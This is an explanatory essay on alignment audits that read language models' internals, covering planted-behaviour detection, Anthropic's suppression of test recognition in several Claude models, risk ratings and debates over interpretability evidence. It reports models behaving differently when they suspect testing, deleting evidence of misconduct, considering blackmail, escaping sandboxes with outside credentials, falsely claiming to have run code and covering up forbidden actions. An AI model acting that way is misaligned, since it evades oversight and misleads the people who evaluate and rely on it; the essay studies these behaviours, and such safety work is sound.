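In one test, five models misbehaved only when their instructions implied that nobody would review the answers. Ten prompting attacks failed to distinguish them from harmless versions, but fine-tuning 5% of the weights succeeded. The method also separated seven AuditBench models from the model they came from, even though the fine-tuning examples were related to the planted behaviours rather than direct examples of them. The researchers chose these seven partly because they showed their behaviours clearly.

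The natural behaviours came from larger open models. Gemma 3 27B, unlike two comparable models, tends to write distressed answers after several rounds of conversation. Training 15% to 25% of the adjustable weights brought out this tendency almost fully in Gemma but not in the other two. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. With 5% of the weights trainable, R was 0.64 for these false claims and 0.00 for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs.

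This method could count as internals-based selection in the strict sense, because two networks with identical outputs can respond differently to the same fine-tuning. With it, the auditor does not need to find the trigger, such as the factors of RSA-2048, but must still suspect the behaviour and be able to write examples of it. Kane and colleagues did not compare the method with other tools in a realistic audit.

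The correct answers are also less certain for the natural cases than for the planted ones. Researchers believed that Qwen had a habit of inventing results but lacked the other two behaviours, because a large automated search had found prompts that triggered the first and none that triggered the others. An unsuccessful search is weaker evidence than a record of what the model was trained to do.

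## How AI companies use internals when deciding on a model

AI companies also inspect their own models before release. Nobody has planted a problem in these models, so there is no known answer to check the findings against. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, a report on the model's abilities and risks that the company published when it released the model, describes one such inspection from 2025 in detail. Anthropic believes this was the first pre-release audit of a leading language model's internals.

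Anthropic examined the internals of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because good test scores might be a poor guide to its behaviour in real use. As training went on, the model wrote more and more often that a test scenario looked like a test, and models rarely do anything harmful after writing this. Testers could discard the runs in which the model mentions a test, but that works only if the model never recognises a test without saying so.

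### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

The researchers first examined what training had changed by comparing an early version of the model with the finished one. They used a sparse autoencoder trained on the middle layer of a partly trained version. The direction labelled "fake or suspicious content" showed the largest increase in activity on invented scenarios that gave the model a chance to misbehave. Its increase also ranked first on a test of research sabotage, third on financial crimes and fifth on blackmail. Directions for fiction, machine-generated text and discussions of AI safety became more active too. Activity changed little on ordinary documents.

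For the invented scenarios, the researchers measured activity only while the model read the prompt, so the model's own written remarks about tests could not have caused the growth. Two directions had become less active, one for "mystical" and often harmful AI characters and one for prompts that describe misaligned AIs. Anthropic takes this decrease as a sign of real improvement. None of the directions that had become more active were related to deception or secrecy, but the company calls these experiments "far from airtight".

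Another comparison used only the models' outputs. A language model gives every possible next token a score z, and the researchers exaggerated the difference between the finished model and an earlier one:

$$z_{\text{amplified}} = z_{\text{final}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{final}} - z_{\text{earlier}})$$

If the word "test" scores 3 in the finished model and 1 in the earlier one, it scores 5 in the amplified model when α is 1. Because this comparison uses only the scores the models give to words, it does not read their internals. The amplified model mentioned tests more often, and often earlier in its answers.

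The researchers then tried to suppress the model's ability to recognize tests. They chose 14 directions, ten from sparse autoencoders and four from pairs of prompts such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". While the model worked on a task, they pushed its activations away from one of these directions at every token. The table shows the results on three sets of tests, with an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, for comparison.

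| Test | Runs in which unaltered Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test | Misaligned actions, unaltered | Misaligned actions, most effective suppression | Misaligned actions, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | About 11% |
| 50 research sabotage scenarios | 100% | 0% | A few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

The 8–9% rate comes from the most effective of 14 directions, and most of the others produced rates between 0% and 5%. With 100 prompts, one or two misaligned actions are hard to distinguish from none. The higher rates are more convincing because the model took no misaligned actions when the researchers pushed it along ten randomly chosen directions from the autoencoder. This control used the same strength as the other autoencoder directions, but it did not match the four directions derived from pairs of prompts,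 whose strengths varied.

In one scenario, the unaltered model refused to delete evidence of its own misconduct and never mentioned a test. When the researchers suppressed the difference between the model's representations of "undergoing testing" and "having a conversation", it deleted the files. This suggests that the model had refused partly because it recognized the test without saying so. But the altered model also wrote no reasoning about the deletion, which is unusual, and Anthropic acknowledges that the intervention may simply have impaired its thinking.

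In longer conversations with an automated auditor, suppression mostly made the model more likely to follow harmful instructions. In one case, the model trained a system on private user data marked "do not use" and wrote that this violated the policy. It did not start pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic suspects that recognising a test reminds the model of its ethical principles, and that the model does not intend to fool anyone.

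The company also checked whether the directions explained the model's behaviour without any intervention. It ran an earlier version of the model ten times on each of the 100 scenarios. Among runs that did not mention a test, activity in four of the directions predicted misaligned actions only slightly better than chance. Recognising a test without mentioning it therefore seems to explain a small part of the variation between runs, at least as measured by these four directions.

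Anthropic concluded that recognising tests accounted for some, but not all, of the improvement over earlier models. The comparison with Claude Sonnet 4 may understate the improvement, because the researchers did not suppress test recognition in that model, and it may also behave better when it recognises a test. If some recognition survived the suppression in Sonnet 4.5, that would bias the comparison in the opposite direction.

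The company released the model and described it as very likely among the most trustworthy yet. The audit had changed how much the company trusted the behavioural tests, and the company recommended making audits of internals a standard part of safety testing. The researchers used the audit to estimate how far a good test score could be relied on. This is a more modest use than Hubinger and colleagues had in mind in 2019, which was to look for the model's objective and reject the model if the objective was wrong.

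### Later Claude models

The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 used more tools. Anthropic writes that it "experimented with interpretability methods", including activation oracles and attribution graphs, which trace how parts of a network affect one another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used their natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into sentences, and found cases where the model appeared to recognise that it was being tested without mentioning it.

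In one scenario, Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down. The model refused on ethical grounds and never mentioned a test, according to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, but the autoencoder's description of its activations included the phrase "safety evaluation context". In 10 of 16 evaluations, such descriptions indicated more than 5% of the time that the model recognised a test. In most of these evaluations, the model's text almost never did. The descriptions can be false, so the 5% figure is hard to interpret unless we know how often they mention a test when the model has not recognised one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues corroborated their case studies with independent methods.

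Suppressing Opus 4.6's ability to recognize tests modestly increased its cooperation with misuse. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz quotes two possible explanations from Anthropic. One is that the tests understate how readily the model would help real users with misuse. The other is that the model detects misuse partly by checking whether a request is a test, in which case it would also do this with real users. Mowshowitz thinks it should not be hard to find out which is right.

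He also reports that the suppression made the model mention tests less often but had little effect on silent recognition. If so, most of the recognition may have remained, and the small change in behaviour is weak evidence that recognition matters little. Researchers need a second way to measure recognition after suppressing it, much as the researchers in Zurich and Tübingen had to fit new probes after training on the old ones.

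For Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model from April 2026, Anthropic again trained a sparse autoencoder on a partly trained version. hugobowne's *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the company's methods, lists directions with labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Anthropic's researchers used gradients to find which of these directions affected the model's behaviour. Gradient-based tools were also the ones that helped auditors in *Pando*.

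The most worrying result came later that month, with Claude Opus 4.7. In an experiment on the model's internals, suppressing its recognition of tests increased deception more than it had in earlier models, allthings.how reports. Anthropic said the finding needed further work but released the model without fully resolving it, even though alignment audits are meant to detect deception.

The decision may still have been right. Suppression creates a state the model may never enter by itself, and a larger effect could come from either a stronger intervention or a less trustworthy model. But a developer who filtered models as MacDermott proposes would have decided beforehand how large an increase should lead them to reject a model.

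Other findings from 2026 concern what a model represents while it acts. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5, released in June, sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its internals indicated it was "aware that these actions are transgressive". This is useful because the same action could come from a mistake, in which case the model would need better information, like the cleaning robot that falsely believes dirt ceases to exist. A model that represents a rule and breaks it needs different training. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, though this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

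By November 2026, the problem that prompted the first audit had grown. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. The company draws on interpretability research, along with monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing.

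Mythos 5.2's behavioural scores had meanwhile improved. One test used more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which the model could solve only by escaping a deliberately weak sandbox (an enclosure that restricts what a program can reach). Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. As with Sonnet 4.5, some of the improvement could come from the model recognising the test. However, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 3.3% while voicing less suspicion that it was being tested, so voiced suspicion alone is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

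### What changed the risk rating

Anthropic's rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment gives some idea of which evidence affects its conclusions. According to a passage from Anthropic quoted in *Claude Opus 4.8*, the rating stayed at "very low" for Opus 4.7, despite the unresolved finding on deception, and then for Opus 4.8. The company still considered the risk higher than for models before Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic corrected the rating in its summary for Mythos 5 from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the document. It reported no new concerning alignment properties in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July.

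Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) raised the rating to "low" in August. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the company disclosed incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. The company kept that rating when it released Mythos 5.1 at the start of September, and three weeks later in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. The higher rating did not stop either release. Evidence from models' behaviour therefore changed the rating, whereas a troubling result from inside a model had not, though the comparison is imperfect because the two kinds of evidence were not equally serious.

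The structure of the argument also limits how much any single inspection can matter. In the August report, Anthropic makes eight main claims. One is that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely. The company supports this with its experience of earlier models and of training processes designed to produce misalignment, the details of how it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment, which includes inspections of internals. Other claims are that models lack strong covert abilities and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from some kinds of misalignment.

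In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz describes how Anthropic updated this argument for its November model. Greater capabilities had weakened the claim based on the alignment assessment, but Anthropic kept its conclusion because it considered the remaining evidence sufficient. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with the "low" rating, but he worries that considering only what has changed since the last model could lead a company to dismiss each small deterioration and rely on an argument for too long.

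As an invented example of what being overdetermined implies for internals, suppose a model starts with a 10% chance of severe hidden misalignment, "low" means a chance below 1%, and a clean reading of internals divides the odds by 3.

| How far the other evidence lowers the odds | Chance without the reading | Chance with a clean reading |
|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 100 | 0.11% | 0.04% |
| By a factor of 5 | 2.2% | 0.7% |

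The reading is equally informative in both rows, but it changes the rating only in the lower one. In February 2026, Neel Nanda wrote that Anthropic had only recently begun to mention interpretability in system cards, and that he considered its uses there experimental and "non-load-bearing". The company has now used such methods on one model after another, so "experimental" is less accurate, but "non-load-bearing" still describes the case of Opus 4.7 and an argument that holds even when the alignment assessment weakens.

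### A record the companies keep themselves

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which wanted to release the models and chose the tests, the directions to suppress and the wording of the conclusions. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, praises the document's candour but argues that Anthropic underestimates how often the model recognises tests. It adds that most of the evaluators are models from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. For Opus 4.7, Anthropic had Mythos Preview review a near-final draft of the alignment section.

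The UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR, which evaluates AI models, are outside organisations that tested the model underlying Mythos 5.2 before release. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR has questioned the method of Anthropic's risk report while affirming that the risk is low. However, outside testers cannot check a reading of the model's internals by testing behaviour alone; they also need to be able to read its activations.

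Finding no hidden objectives in a series of released models is also weak evidence that they had none. Suppose a company inspects ten models, three of which have a hidden objective, with tools that catch each one 10% of the time. The chance that it finds nothing is 0.9³, or about 73%. With tools that catch 90%, the chance would be 0.1%. The published record would look the same in both cases, because nobody can count the problems an inspection missed. The blind audits give some idea of detection rates, but only for planted problems.

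### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has studied the same problem through the text that its models write. With Apollo Research, another organisation that tests models, it investigated the covert pursuit of unwanted goals. The Decoder reports that covert actions became more common when the researchers removed remarks about tests from a model's written reasoning, and rarer when they added such remarks. Anthropic's suppression experiments were similar but edited activations instead of words. Edits to words are easier to check, but the researchers have nothing to edit if a model recognises a test without mentioning it.

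This limitation is becoming more important. Lindsey (2026) notes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If models do more of their work outside their written reasoning, companies will need tools that read activations, and those tools may not be ready.

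*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved that year from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability", in which researchers work directly on safety problems and use measurable tasks to check their progress. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after it was published, Nanda presented the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a model for this approach. He said researchers had spent years seeking a near-complete understanding of networks, but what worked was subtracting the activations on one prompt from those on another.

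Nanda's account oversimplifies the result. He described a model that appeared perfectly aligned because it had recognised the tests. But in Anthropic's own results, most of the improvement over Claude Sonnet 4 held up, and an autoencoder direction was among the most effective at changing behaviour in the longer conversations. The example still supports his main point that a simple tool can be useful if researchers have a clear way to measure whether it helps.

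Nanda's team also reads transcripts from the training of Gemini 3, Google's model, looking for strange behaviour. Nanda considers this suitable work for interpretability researchers, even when it doesn't involve internals, because they have experience finding out what drives a model's behaviour. A developer who rejected a model because of such transcripts would be selecting on outputs.

A year later, Anthropic's team announced a similar change. Lindsey writes that the team had mainly tried to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now gives more weight to work that could affect safety within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models for misalignment they don't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It is also continuing some basic research.

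Both teams have therefore moved away from the goal that matters most for internals-based selection, which is confirming that a network contains no proxy objective. A developer would have to do this to reject every model that has one. Nanda calls the hope of reverse-engineering a model to say for sure that it contains no deception "pretty narrow". The tools he prefers can raise suspicions and test particular explanations, which is enough to reject some bad models but not to certify a good one.

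### Whether evidence from internals persuades

*To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, by the safety research organisation Redwood Research, argues that decision-makers would be unlikely to act on an alarming finding from a transparency tool. Redwood imagines a reporter like the one that answers questions about the diamond in the vault. The reporter's output indicates that a proposed action would have very bad consequences, which are probably intended, but people can't see how the action would cause them, even after an explanation. Redwood expects that this would not trigger a strong response, such as withdrawing the model, even if theory and experiments supported the reporter extremely well. Redwood also expects no strong response to a deception probe that gives high readings whenever a model has a chance to escape.

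The argument is about what persuades people, so it holds even if the tool is right. Withdrawing a model costs a company a great deal, and the people who decide may not be able to judge a probe's result, though they can judge a transcript in which the model sabotages a project. Even experts can hesitate to trust probes, as the auditors in the sandbagging game did when they discounted a correct warning.

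Redwood allows several exceptions. A tool could lead auditors to an input that makes the model do something plainly terrible, and that behavior would then serve as the evidence. Staff who trust the tool could tighten safeguards that impose little burden. Researchers could use a robust detector to develop ways of removing misalignment. A company could also commit itself in advance, perhaps by contract, to act on a certain reading. But the critic Nathan Calvin, in a list of complaints that Mowshowitz reproduces, says Anthropic's current safety policy abandons the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not provide enough assurance about risk.

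Redwood also warns against searching too hard for incriminating inputs, because with enough optimisation any model might be made to look misaligned. A similar concern applies to the suppression experiments. They turn a reading of the model's internals into behaviour anyone can understand, such as deleting files, but a sceptic can reply that the researchers caused the behaviour by interfering with the model. Anthropic's use of random directions partly answers that objection.

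Commenters on Redwood's article suggested that interpretability researchers should take it as a challenge to explain their findings better. Nanda gives a more substantial reply in his talk, though he did not address it to Redwood. He imagines a model putting a serious security flaw into important monitoring code. The behaviour is obvious, but the model may just have been confused. He expects no proper response unless somebody can show rigorously what happened and why. On this view, behaviour alone may not persuade anyone either, and internals can help to rule out confusion.

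Redwood accepts that internals could help in this way, but only by giving minor or moderate support to one interpretation of what a model did. The two positions differ mainly on how strong that support can be. The case Nanda describes is more common for now, because Anthropic's models have already done things that need explaining. Lindsey reports that his team has investigated attacks on real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. He says these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" at the time.

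Outsiders will believe such an explanation only if they trust whoever provides it. Calvin's list also includes a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that incidents of hacking by Claude were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". The company later walked the letter back.
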